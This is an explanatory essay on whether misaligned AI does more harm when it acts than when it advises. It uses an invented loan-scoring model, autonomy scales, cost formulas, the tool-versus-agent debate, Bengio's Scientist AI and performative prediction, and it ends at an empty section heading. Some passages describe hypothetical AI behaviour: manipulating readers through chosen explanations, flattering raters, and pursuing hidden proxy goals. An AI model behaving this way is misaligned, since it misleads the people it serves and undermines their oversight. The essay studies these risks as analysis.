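# Whether misaligned AI does more harm when it acts than when it advises

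## Advice, action and the scales that separate them

Some AI systems produce a score, a forecast or a recommendation, which a person uses or ignores. Others carry out the decision, for example by sending a letter or moving money. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since the 1970s about how to divide work between a person and a computer, and language models that can operate software have revived the argument. A narrower question is how much the division matters when the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

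### One loan model, two arrangements

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay their loans. For most loans, it will not know for years whether they did, so it trains a scoring model on whether past borrowers made every payment on time in their first twelve months, which it can measure sooner. This is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The two usually agree, but not for someone like a wedding photographer who earns most of the year's money in one season, pays late in February and still repays in full by the end of the loan. The model gives such people low scores because its training rewarded low scores for late payers.

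A *misaligned objective* is a goal a system pursues that differs from what its designers, its users or the people it affects want. Here the model pursues punctuality in year one, while the bank wants repayment. The OECD (2022) notes in its framework for classifying AI systems that a system optimising for an imperfectly specified goal may drift away from the behaviour people intended.

In January the bank's model shows a loan officer its score and the word "refuse", and the officer reads the file and decides. This is an *advisory system*, whose output takes effect only if a person carries it out. In June the bank connects the same model, unchanged, to its letter-writing software, and every applicant below the cut-off gets a refusal within a minute. The bank now has an *acting system*, whose output takes effect without a person deciding on each case.

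The June arrangement needs little sophistication. An *agent* now usually means a language model with tools that let it change files, accounts, money or messages over several steps. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and the large AI companies do not agree on one either. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The loan model is hardly an agent in either sense, but it still acts.

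Unlike random error, a misaligned objective skews decisions the same way every time. The model refuses photographers in every branch and every month, and running it again returns the same refusal. A clerk who drops a zero from someone's income also causes a wrong refusal, but that mistake can happen to anybody, and a second look at the file will often find it. A second look at the model's refusal helps only if the reviewer has the real goal in mind and enough information to judge by it.

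Misalignment also differs from misuse, where a person uses a system for a bad purpose. A manager who raises the cut-off for one postcode to keep certain people out is misusing the model, and could do the same with a model that measured repayment perfectly. The distinction is not always clear. A bank that learns about the photographers and leaves the model running has moved some way from misalignment towards misuse.

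### Three questions about harm

People who argue about whether AI should act or only advise tend to run three questions together. How often does the system produce a misaligned output? How often does that output take effect? And how far does the damage spread before someone corrects it? For the loan model the answers multiply:

wrongful refusals = *n* × *m* × *f* × *t*

where *n* is the number of applications a month, *m* the share on which the model wrongly recommends refusal, *f* the share of those that take effect, and *t* the number of months until someone fixes the model. In the advisory arrangement *f* is the *follow rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that people carry out.

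Take an invented example in which 1,000 people apply for loans each month and the model wrongly recommends refusing 40 of them. In January, when the model only advises, officers follow 80% of the wrong recommendations, so 32 people a month lose a loan they should have had. One officer notices that many of the rejected applicants are solvent photographers and complains to head office, which gets the model fixed after two months. By then, 64 people have been wrongly refused. In June, when the model acts on its own, all 40 wrong refusals go out each month without anyone reading them. The fault lasts twelve months, until the annual audit, and 480 people are wrongly refused.

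The acting system does 7.5 times the harm of the advisory one. Removing the officers' chance to say no accounts for a factor of 1.25, and delay accounts for the remaining factor of six. Under different assumptions, the gap closes or reverses. If the officers sign everything and never complain, the total is 480 in both arrangements. If an auditor checks the automatic refusals every week and fixes the model after the first check, the acting system wrongs about ten people, far fewer than the advisory one. *m* may also change, since a language model may behave differently once it has tools.

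### When advice becomes an act

*From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026), published in *Minds and Machines*, proposes four criteria for telling advice from what Rashid calls performative action: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. A companion essay, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, puts them as plain questions. Does the system have effects beyond its own output? Does it choose how to do the job, rather than follow exact orders? Would the result be difficult to reverse? Is anything of moral weight at stake, such as somebody's rights or money, or people's trust in an institution? Where the answer is yes, Rashid argues, people have handed over executable authority and are no longer dealing with an assistant.

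Rashid worries about losing the pause between knowing and doing, when a person can still ask whether to act at all. The essay describes the pause disappearing for the sake of convenience, as software that once suggested a fix for a slow computer starts applying it.

The June loan model gets a mixed result on this test. It changes something outside itself, and a refused mortgage matters to the applicant. The refusal is only partly reversible, since the bank can withdraw its letter the next morning but cannot give back a flat that another buyer has taken. The model fails on choice of means because it can do only one thing, in one way. If an act must meet all four criteria, automatic refusal is not an act. This seems the wrong answer for anyone interested in harm, because the model's lack of options does not make the photographer any better off.

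Rashid's criteria are better suited to the subject they were written for, language models that pick among software tools, where the choice of means multiplies the ways things can go wrong. Separating advisory from acting systems is simpler, and the causal criterion is enough for it, with the added condition that no person decides on the case between the system's output and its effect. Without that condition, advice would also count as action, since it changes the world through the people who take it. Irreversibility and moral weight then affect how bad each act is.

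### The main scales

Two boxes are too few for most real arrangements, and engineers have long used finer divisions. A *level of automation* is a position on a scale of how much of a task the machine does and how much say a person keeps. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles that search, recover objects and handle things with mechanical arms. In the form that later papers usually reprint, its ten levels run roughly as follows:

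1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

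In January the loan model is at level 4. In June it is at level 7 if the branch receives a list of the day's refusals, and at level 8 if staff have to look them up. The border between advising and acting falls between levels 5 and 6, as long as clicking "approve" counts as a decision, because from level 6 on a system can act without anyone's approval.

The scale mixes two of the three questions about harm. Levels 1 to 6 mostly concern whether an output takes effect, while levels 7 to 10 concern what the person is told afterwards, and so how soon anyone could notice a fault. The scale was developed for underwater arms whose operator chose the goal of each job, so it addressed the danger of a clumsy or broken machine more than that of a machine consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

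Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the main refinement in 2000. They divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision) and gave each stage its own level of automation. The loan model shows why this helps. In both January and June, it gathers credit files and turns them into scores with almost no human involvement, and only the last two stages change. The faulty proxy is in the analysis stage, which the bank had automated from the start, so the score the officer receives in January already contains the mistake. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also told designers to weigh the harm from bad outcomes separately from the level of automation, which later users of such scales have not always done.

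The public is more familiar with the levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) through driver assistance and partial, conditional and high automation to 5 (full). They grade what the car can do and whether a driver must watch the road or stand ready to take over. They are a poor analogy for lending, because a driver can see a lorry coming but a bank can't see which refused applicants would have repaid their loans. On this scale, the January model would be at level 0, which includes systems that only give warnings, and the June model would be near level 4, which needs no human standby within a limited domain.

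The OECD framework has four levels of "action autonomy", adapted from aviation. With no autonomy, people use or disregard the output at will. With low autonomy, the system acts if a person agrees. With medium autonomy, it acts unless a person vetoes, and with high autonomy, it acts without human involvement. By these definitions, the January model has no autonomy and the June model has high autonomy.

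Credit scoring is one of the framework's worked examples, and the experts who classified it gave it low autonomy. Yet the OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the slides for the framework's launch that February, lists it as medium. The difference matters in practice, because if the loan officer is off sick for a week, a low-autonomy system sends out no refusals while a medium-autonomy system sends out all of them. In a public survey, 26 people completed a classification of the credit-scoring system. The question on autonomy had three possible answers, and none drew more than about half of the respondents. They agreed well about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A likely explanation is that "a credit-scoring system" does not have a level of autonomy until someone describes how the bank uses it.

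*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role, a scale that other frameworks now borrow. An *operator* (level 1) plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A *collaborator* (level 2) shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* (level 3) gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and may be able to pause the agent but cannot take over. An *approver* (level 4) hears from the agent only in risky or consequential situations. An *observer* (level 5) watches and has an emergency stop.

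Feng and colleagues call the user an "approver" at level 4, but a model that needs a loan officer to confirm every refusal is at level 1, where they put any agent that may not act without consent. Level 4 would describe a June model that refuses small loans by itself and sends large ones to an officer.

The table places three versions of the loan model on each scale. The middle column adds an *approval step*, which means a person must consent before the system's action takes effect. Here, the software prepares the refusal letter and an officer clicks to send it. The last row uses a 2026 scale of permissions, which the next part explains.

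| Scale | Officer reads the score and decides | Officer clicks to send each refusal | Refusals go out automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | 4 | 5 | 7 or 8 |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, last two stages | decision 4, action low | decision 5, action high | both high |
| Driving levels (0–5), by analogy | 0 | no good match | about 4 |
| OECD (none to high) | none | low | high |
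| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | 1 | 1 | 5, or 4 if large loans go to an officer |
| Zheng and colleagues (A1–A5) | A2 | A3 | A4, or A3 with an easy reversal |

### Capability, permission and what people actually do

Feng and colleagues argue that a system can improve without moving up these scales. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. To illustrate this, they describe a research assistant at all five levels, keeping its model, tools and request fixed and changing only the design of the interaction. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background with nobody watching, has little agency and a lot of autonomy, much like the June loan model.

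Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a procedure. All six authors work at ExxonMobil, and they wrote the framework for a company that has to approve many AI projects. Assessors grade each system on two scales. Capability levels C1 to C5 describe what the system can do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation, and permission levels A1 to A5 describe what the organisation allows it to do. Assessors start with capability, which sets a ceiling on permission, and then judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they lower the permission level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the project goes back for redesign.

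Advice gives way to action at the third level of permission. At A2 the system only advises, and the paper warns that bad advice can "indirectly degrade human decisions". At A3 the system executes tasks under supervision, so "failures become actions rather than advice". Human approval, the ability to undo the action, or some other mitigation limits the damage at this level. At A4 people set goals and constraints in advance and no longer supervise the steps, and at A5 they set only policy. Whether an action can be reversed depends on the job. The paper classes a coding agent's change to a version-controlled repository as reversible, because programmers can restore the earlier version, and a control command to a chemical plant as irreversible.

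The loan model doesn't fit this framework neatly. Zheng and colleagues place many traditional machine learning applications at C1, where a plain scoring model seems to belong. Their table caps C1 systems at A1, where a person calls the tool and corrects its mistakes immediately. Yet the January model already gives advice at A2, and a few lines of code take it to A4. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. That statement seems a better guide to harm than the cap, because a system needs very little capability to do damage if someone has set its output to trigger actions directly.

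The scales above all record how a system is designed or what the rules allow, not what people do with the control they keep, such as whether the officer reads the file. Users of agents may not even know what their role is. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

### What the scales leave out

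The scales are useful for describing how people and AI systems divide a task. A regulator and a bank can use them to agree on what "a human in the loop" requires, and researchers can use them to vary one thing at a time. But the scales don't measure harm, and frameworks that tie risk to level mostly stipulate the link.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) set out an explicit rule in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. They adopt the five user roles and map levels 1 and 2 to low risk, 3 and 4 to medium and 5 to high. They then score twelve further dimensions from 1 to 3, with separate scores for the authority to act and the reversibility of actions, and a single 3 puts the system in the top tier. This is cautious, and perhaps sensible for a company's intake form, but it gives an odd result for the loan model. Applicants' credit files would presumably count as regulated data, which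 scores 3, so the January and June versions both land in the top tier because of the data they read. The system's role in credit decisions is recorded on a supplementary checklist, which affects the recommended controls but not the tier.

Some human-factors researchers doubt that levels of automation predict much, even in the settings they were designed for. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, describe such models as being "of questionable predictive value" and report that they had been of little use in forecasting performance. Their criticism concerns how well operators and machines work together, so the level may still matter to people outside the control room. But it is a reason to be more cautious about assuming that a higher level means more harm.

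The scales mislead most at the approval step. Suppose the officer who clicks to send each refusal has 300 of them to clear before lunch, a manager who tracks the backlog, and no credit file on the screen, and so clicks. Depending on the scale, this arrangement rates 5 out of 10, "low", or level 1, because the officer may refuse consent at any time. But in the arithmetic of harm, *f* is close to 1, the same as in June, and *t* is no shorter unless somebody notices the pattern. The officer has what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority, effective control over the outcome, has passed to the model. All of these scales therefore place the arrangement too low. They can also place a system too high. If a careful auditor rereads an automatic system's refusals every Friday and has the power to reverse them, the system still gets a high number, though it may involve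 more human judgment than the officer's approvals do.

Placing the arrangement correctly would require information that none of the scales include, such as how long officers spend on each file and how often they override the machine's recommendation. Even the override rate is ambiguous, because officers who never override may have a very good model or may have stopped reading, a habit called automation bias that many experiments have studied. To tell the two apart, the bank could add a few refusals it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the officers send.

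## Theoretical arguments for and against keeping AI advisory

The best-known argument for keeping AI advisory comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making superintelligent machines safe. He objected that the group assumed such a machine would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces that part of the critique, which people were still answering more than a decade later.

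### Tool AI

Karnofsky's example of a *tool* was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the answer can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky described a tool as software with two instructions. The first is to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The second is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. An *agent* has the same first instruction, but its second is to execute the action. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose whether the software reports the action or executes it. The bank did this with a single loan model, which displayed refusals in January and sent them in June.

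Karnofsky had in mind a tool like a route planner, which has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Others who discussed question-answering machines at the time often pictured an "oracle", a dangerous agent locked in a box and made to answer. Karnofsky's tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deception. He therefore thought a very intelligent tool would be far safer than an equally intelligent agent, and that people could use it to work out how to build safe agents, if they still wanted them.

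Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. He argued that a tool would not need freedom to act in order to gather data, because it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. He thought people who would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals were unlikely to apply anyone's safety theory, so they would have to be stopped by security measures.

*Tools versus agents*, a short post, gives an extreme example. Someone asks a tool AI to prevent human suffering, and it returns two plans, one to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anybody can choose correctly between them, whereas an agent that happened to score the first plan higher would have started carrying it out. But the choice is easy only because the AI describes each plan honestly in one line.

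### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that people often can't check a plan even when the machine displays all of it. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move, for example, is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. A laboratory can test the protein, though, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line no matter who wrote it. But when the only test is to carry out the plan and wait, a person who approves it is mostly trusting the source.

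Designers might then require explanations that people can understand. Yudkowsky thought this created a new problem, because a program that selects explanations by their effect on the reader is already optimising over people. In an example from the online discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and takes their own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

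Karnofsky's defenders reasonably replied that Google Maps finds a route before displaying it, and that its display code doesn't depend on whether drivers follow the route. The example of a manipulative advisor requires a program that scores its wording by what readers do next, and developers don't have to write such a program.

This defence is weaker for language models than it was for the software of 2012, because developers now train the wording of the advice as well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes learning to give answers that human raters will like as one of the two main forces in the training of current general-purpose systems. Such training favours answers that win approval, whether or not they are right. People therefore follow the advice more often, which increases the harm that bad advice does.

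Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best plan, but thought that building it safely would take mostly the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also admitted that he had made little progress in working out exactly what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion.

### Competition from systems that act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents even if tools are safer. One reason is that people are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the firm's speed, while a rival that removes the overseer has no such limit. Another is that people eventually add little to the AI's decisions. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later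 picked among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, since a system that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run next learns more from the same effort. The essay also gives a short proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always report instead of acting. Where acting helps, the agent can do better.

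The proof assumes that the agent has the right goal. An agent with the wrong goal also does at least as well as the matching tool at achieving that goal, but people may be worse off as a result. Gwern's argument is therefore much better as a prediction that companies will build agents than as a reason to want them. The prediction has held up well. Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, but the leading AI companies now compete to build agents.

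Competition can also cause an organisation to lose most of the benefit of an advisory system even if it keeps the human approval step. Gwern expects users to check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more, and describes operational pressure slowly leading the human overseers of military drones to approve decisions without real scrutiny.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues have revived the idea of a machine that only answers questions. Their design, "Scientist AI", is meant to remove the motive for manipulation and has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. An inference machine then averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well, and reports the probability that an answer is true. If two equally good theories give conflicting predictions about whether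 an action is harmful, the system reports a middling probability.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness, and argue that losing control of an AI system requires all three. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit affordances to reporting probabilities, and have no goals. Its training objective has one best answer to each question, so there is no room to choose an answer for its effects. Real training only approximates that answer, and much of the research plan addresses the resulting error.

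The line between predicting and acting is less sharp than this argument suggests. Bengio and colleagues call a chess-playing program goal-directed because it prefers winning, and an ordinary classifier not goal-directed. But a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it ranks first. They concede that a user could similarly turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results.

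A predictor used as an adviser still has an advantage over an agent. Developers can select an agent's outputs for bringing about certain results, even against resistance, while they select a predictor's outputs for being true. People can still cause harm by using a predictor's answers badly, but selecting for truth does not favor answers slanted to encourage that misuse.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into a formal argument. During training, the system receives most text as a record that somebody said something. "Company X says its product is safe" counts as evidence about the company, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its predictions. The main theorem bounds the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

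chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If predictors that start from random settings are grouped by training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't give either number. The argument that both are small is that a serious plot would need many coordinated false reassurances, which rarely arise by accident and which training doesn't reward.

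The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes from too little data, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also would not have helped the wedding photographers, because even a perfectly honest predictor would have predicted that they probably wouldn't make every payment on time in the first year. The bank mistakenly treated this as a prediction about whether they would repay. Scientist AI removes one source of misalignment, hidden goals that arise in training, but it does not prevent people from asking the wrong question.

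*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more broadly that the design would run into the same alignment failures as agents. There are also practical doubts. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding agents. He proposes using the predictor first as a guardrail, then turning it into an agent by asking which actions would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Wiblin's summary reports critics' worry that the system will arrive too late to matter. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale version would cost billions.

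*AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the guardrail role with an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences before the patch is installed. If software then blocks the patch automatically, no person decides on the case, so the system is acting and no longer strictly advising. Its only action is to block, but it can do damage by blocking a patch that people urgently need.

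### Against full autonomy

Other researchers would let AI act, but not with full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of agent, from models whose output has no effect on which steps a program takes to models that create and run new code. They consider fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. They oppose only systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and think agents that leave people some control have a better balance of risks and benefits.

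The paper argues from a survey of research and product marketing and doesn't measure harm at each level of autonomy. Its most vivid case comes from 1980, when computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The case is a good argument for human control, but those people had a second source of information, which a loan officer who sees only an AI's score lacks.

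Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define the top level differently, as a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. But they say that autonomous weapons one level down, which only adapt to their surroundings, would threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw them. This suggests that oversight and stakes matter more than the level. Neither paper's prohibition would cover the June loan model, which wrongly refuses people even though it writes no code and has a fixed objective.

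Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, bring large economic gains, and compensate for human error and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a machine with general human-level intelligence should remain under some human control. Adewumi and colleagues cite a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but ask whose laws those would be and how anyone could verify that the weapons reliably obey them. The point about human error deserves a fuller answer than either paper gives, because people also overrule machines that are right.

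### Putting a price on approval

A rough way to answer Yudkowsky's question about what approval gains is to price both kinds of mistake. Say a system handles *N* cases, and its output is misaligned in a share *q* of them (the *m* of the loan formula). Each misaligned output that takes effect does *L* of damage. If the system acts, they all take effect:

cost of acting = *N* × *q* × *L*

If the system advises, people carry out a share *f* of the misaligned outputs. They also override a share *o* of the sound ones, and each needless override costs *C* in delay, repeated work or a worse decision:

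cost of advising = *f* × *N* × *q* × *L* + *o* × *N* × (1 − *q*) × *C*

Researchers have run experiments on how often people follow AI advice and have measured the cost of overrides in lending and hiring, but the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases, its output is misaligned in 2% of them, and each misaligned output that is carried out loses $5,000. If the AI acts on its own, the loss is $1.0 million. If it only advises, people also reject 10% of its sound outputs, at a cost of $500 each, or $490,000 in total. When people follow 90% of the misaligned outputs, they lose another $900,000, which brings the cost of advising to $1.39 million. When they follow only 30%, advising costs $0.79 million. The two arrangements cost the same when people follow 51% of the misaligned outputs.

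The result depends on how well people can tell misaligned outputs from sound ones. At a follow rate of 0.9, they reject 10% of each, which is no better than rejecting at random. Because there are 49 sound outputs for each misaligned one, they also reject 49 sound outputs for every misaligned one they catch, which is expensive. At these prices, advising costs less than acting only if people are more than 4.9 times as likely to reject a misaligned output as a sound one. Approving everything unread costs $1.0 million, the same as letting the system act and $390,000 less than rejecting at random.

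Human review also does more harm than good once the system is reliable enough. Reviewers with a follow rate of 0.3 and an override rate of 10% are worth having only if more than about 1.4% of outputs are misaligned. Their wages raise that threshold. In the example, they save $210,000 before wages, so review is worthwhile only if their time costs the bank no more than $21 a case.

This calculation adds everyone's losses together. If applicants bear most of *L* while the bank bears *C*, automation will save the bank money well before it lowers the total.

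### Longer chains, reversals and shared advice

Mitchell and colleagues warn that errors cascade when an agent takes several steps before anyone looks, and this has since happened with deployed agents. If each misaligned task has five steps and each step does another $5,000 of damage, a person who must approve every step can prevent the remaining damage by ending the task. But that person also has five chances to stop a sound task, which costs $500. Under these assumptions, the break-even follow rate rises from 0.51 to 0.83, so even fairly careless reviewers are worth having. A single decision on the whole plan would cost even less if people could judge the plan as well as they judge each step, but this is doubtful for an agent that changes its plan as it goes.

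Reversibility can instead favor letting the AI act. If someone later catches four in five mistakes and undoes them for $200 each, the average loss per misaligned output falls from $5,000 to $1,160. Letting the AI act then costs less than reviewers' needless overrides alone, so review isn't worthwhile even if it catches every misaligned output. But if mistakes are permanent and cost $50,000 each, almost any review that does slightly better than chance is worthwhile.

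| Illustrative case | Acting | Advising, *f* = 0.9 | Advising, *f* = 0.3 | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, $5,000 loss | $1.0m | $1.39m | $0.79m | 0.51 |
| Five steps, approval at each | $5.0m | $5.69m | $2.43m | 0.83 |
| Most mistakes cheap to undo | $0.23m | $0.70m | $0.56m | none |
| Permanent, $50,000 loss | $10.0m | $9.49m | $3.49m | 0.95 |

These figures are based on a constant override rate of 10%. In practice, people might reject more advice when the stakes are high, and some of the extra rejections would be mistakes.

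The formula omits the number of people who receive the advice, but that number matters when one system serves many deciders, because its errors then fall on the same people. Suppose 10,000 people each apply to five banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 2% of them. If the banks err independently, the chance that all five wrongly refuse a given person is about three in a billion. If all five automate refusals with the same model, 200 people cannot borrow anywhere. Having the model only advise protects applicants only to the extent that the officers at each bank think for themselves. If the officers decide independently whether to follow the model, 118 people are shut out at a follow rate of 0.9 and fewer than one, on average, at 0.3.

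Gwern makes a related point about Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a harmless tool. It controls no cars, but so many drivers follow its routes that it changes the traffic, and finding the quickest route for each driver can make everyone slower. Wide reach can also outweigh a low follow rate. If users follow 30% of its advice, an adviser that handles four times as many cases as an agent does more damage through misaligned outputs. But more users also make it more likely that somebody will notice the fault, and one complaint may lead to a fix for everyone.

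### Formal and real authority

The harm model treats the follow rate as given, but economists have a theory of where it comes from. In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described how one person can keep formal authority while another gains real authority. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among projects, some of them disastrous, and either can work to find out which is which. A boss who knows the projects picks the best one. A boss who doesn't know accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could still say no.

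With *E* as the chance that the boss becomes informed and *e* the chance that the subordinate does, the boss's expected payoff is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − cost of effort

where *B* is what the boss gets from their own favourite project and *α* is the fraction of it they get from the subordinate's favourite. A little more effort by the boss is worth (1 − *αe*) × *B*. As the subordinate becomes better informed or better aligned, this shrinks, and a sensible boss checks less. Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate, which describes the loan officer with 300 refusals to clear before lunch.

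The same logic applies to the figures above. Reading a file saves the bank at most *q* × *L*, or $100 on average, even if the officer catches every misaligned output. If the model improves until only 0.2% of outputs are misaligned, reading is worth at most $10, and an officer whose time costs more than that has good reason to skim. The follow rate then rises because the model has improved. Total harm may still fall, since officers who catch 70% of errors at the old rate let through $300,000 of damage, while officers who catch none at the new rate let through $100,000. But in that case the approval step no longer prevents any harm, even though it still appears on the organisation chart.

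The theory implies that a right to refuse advice protects people only if the decider gains enough from refusing competently to justify the effort. It also favors delegating the decision in one respect, because a subordinate works harder when the boss can no longer overrule the result. This has little bearing on a loan model, whose performance does not depend on whether it can be overruled. The theory also assumes that the boss knows how far the subordinate's interests match their own. If the model has a hidden misaligned objective, that assumption fails and the loan officer trusts the model too much.

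### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Advice can also do harm when it is accurate. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcome being predicted. In one of their examples, a bank that predicts a borrower will default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted default raises the interest rate, which adds 0.4 points to the actual default rate. If the bank forecasts 6%, 8.4% of the borrowers default. The bank retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 8.4%, and 9.4% default. With further retraining, the process settles at 10%, where the forecast matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *stable*. They prove that, under certain conditions on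 how the bank scores its errors, repeated retraining settles down when outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast, but may not when they respond strongly.

At the stable point, the model is perfectly calibrated for the group, but its forecast causes 4% of the borrowers to default. An auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong. Keeping the system advisory reduces the effect if people use the forecast less often. If loan officers let it set the price of only half the loans, the default rate settles at 7.5%, and the forecast adds 1.5 percentage points to that rate instead of four.

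Bengio and colleagues have proposed two ways round this problem. In 2025 they suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence, so that an election forecast, for instance, does not sway the election. For the borrowers the answer would be 6%, which is correct for that imagined world but too low for any bank that uses it. Their 2026 paper proposes that the predictor forecast the effects of publishing each possible answer. Where several answers would each make themselves true, the surrounding software picks one by explicit rules that people can audit, but a program is still choosing among outcomes.

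All of this depends on people reacting to the forecast. Wiblin compares Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no preference about whether it rains. The comparison is reassuring partly because forecasts don't affect the rain, but they do affect how borrowers and voters behave.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

Also in 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled a machine that optimizes a proxy for what people value. People in the model value several things that compete for limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. They derive the conditions under which optimizing this proxy indefinitely makes people arbitrarily badly off, however sensible it looked at the start.

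For example, a bank might have ten staff days a week to divide between chasing late payers and finding solvent customers with irregular incomes. For simplicity, the value to the bank is the number of days spent on one multiplied by the number spent on the other. The bank starts with two days of chasing and eight of finding, worth 16. A planning system that counts only punctual payments keeps moving days to chasing. At five and five, the value has risen to 25, and everyone is pleased with the system. At nine and one it falls to 9, and at ten and zero it is zero.

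If the system acts, it goes straight to ten and zero. If it recommends moving one day at a time, a manager can stop at five and five, but only by keeping track of the customers the system ignores. A manager who watches only the punctuality figures sees steady improvement and has no reason to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people do better if they can revise the objective as they go, and advice gives them natural occasions to do so. A system that acts but pauses regularly for people to review its objective would give them the same chance.

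The result depends on competition for resources and on optimisation that continues without limit. A loan model with a fixed cut-off hardly optimises after training, so it refuses the same kinds of people every month and does not get steadily worse. An agent that could also change the cut-off, the advertising and the staff rota to raise punctuality would have many more ways to deplete things that nobody measures.

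## Experiments on people given wrong advice

A person who reviews a machine's advice prevents harm only if they reject some of the bad advice. Psychologists began measuring how often people do this in the 1990s, when aircraft cockpits were getting more automatic warnings. They studied automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. This habit leads to *commission errors*, where people follow wrong advice, and *omission errors*, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

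### A flight simulator with a fallible assistant

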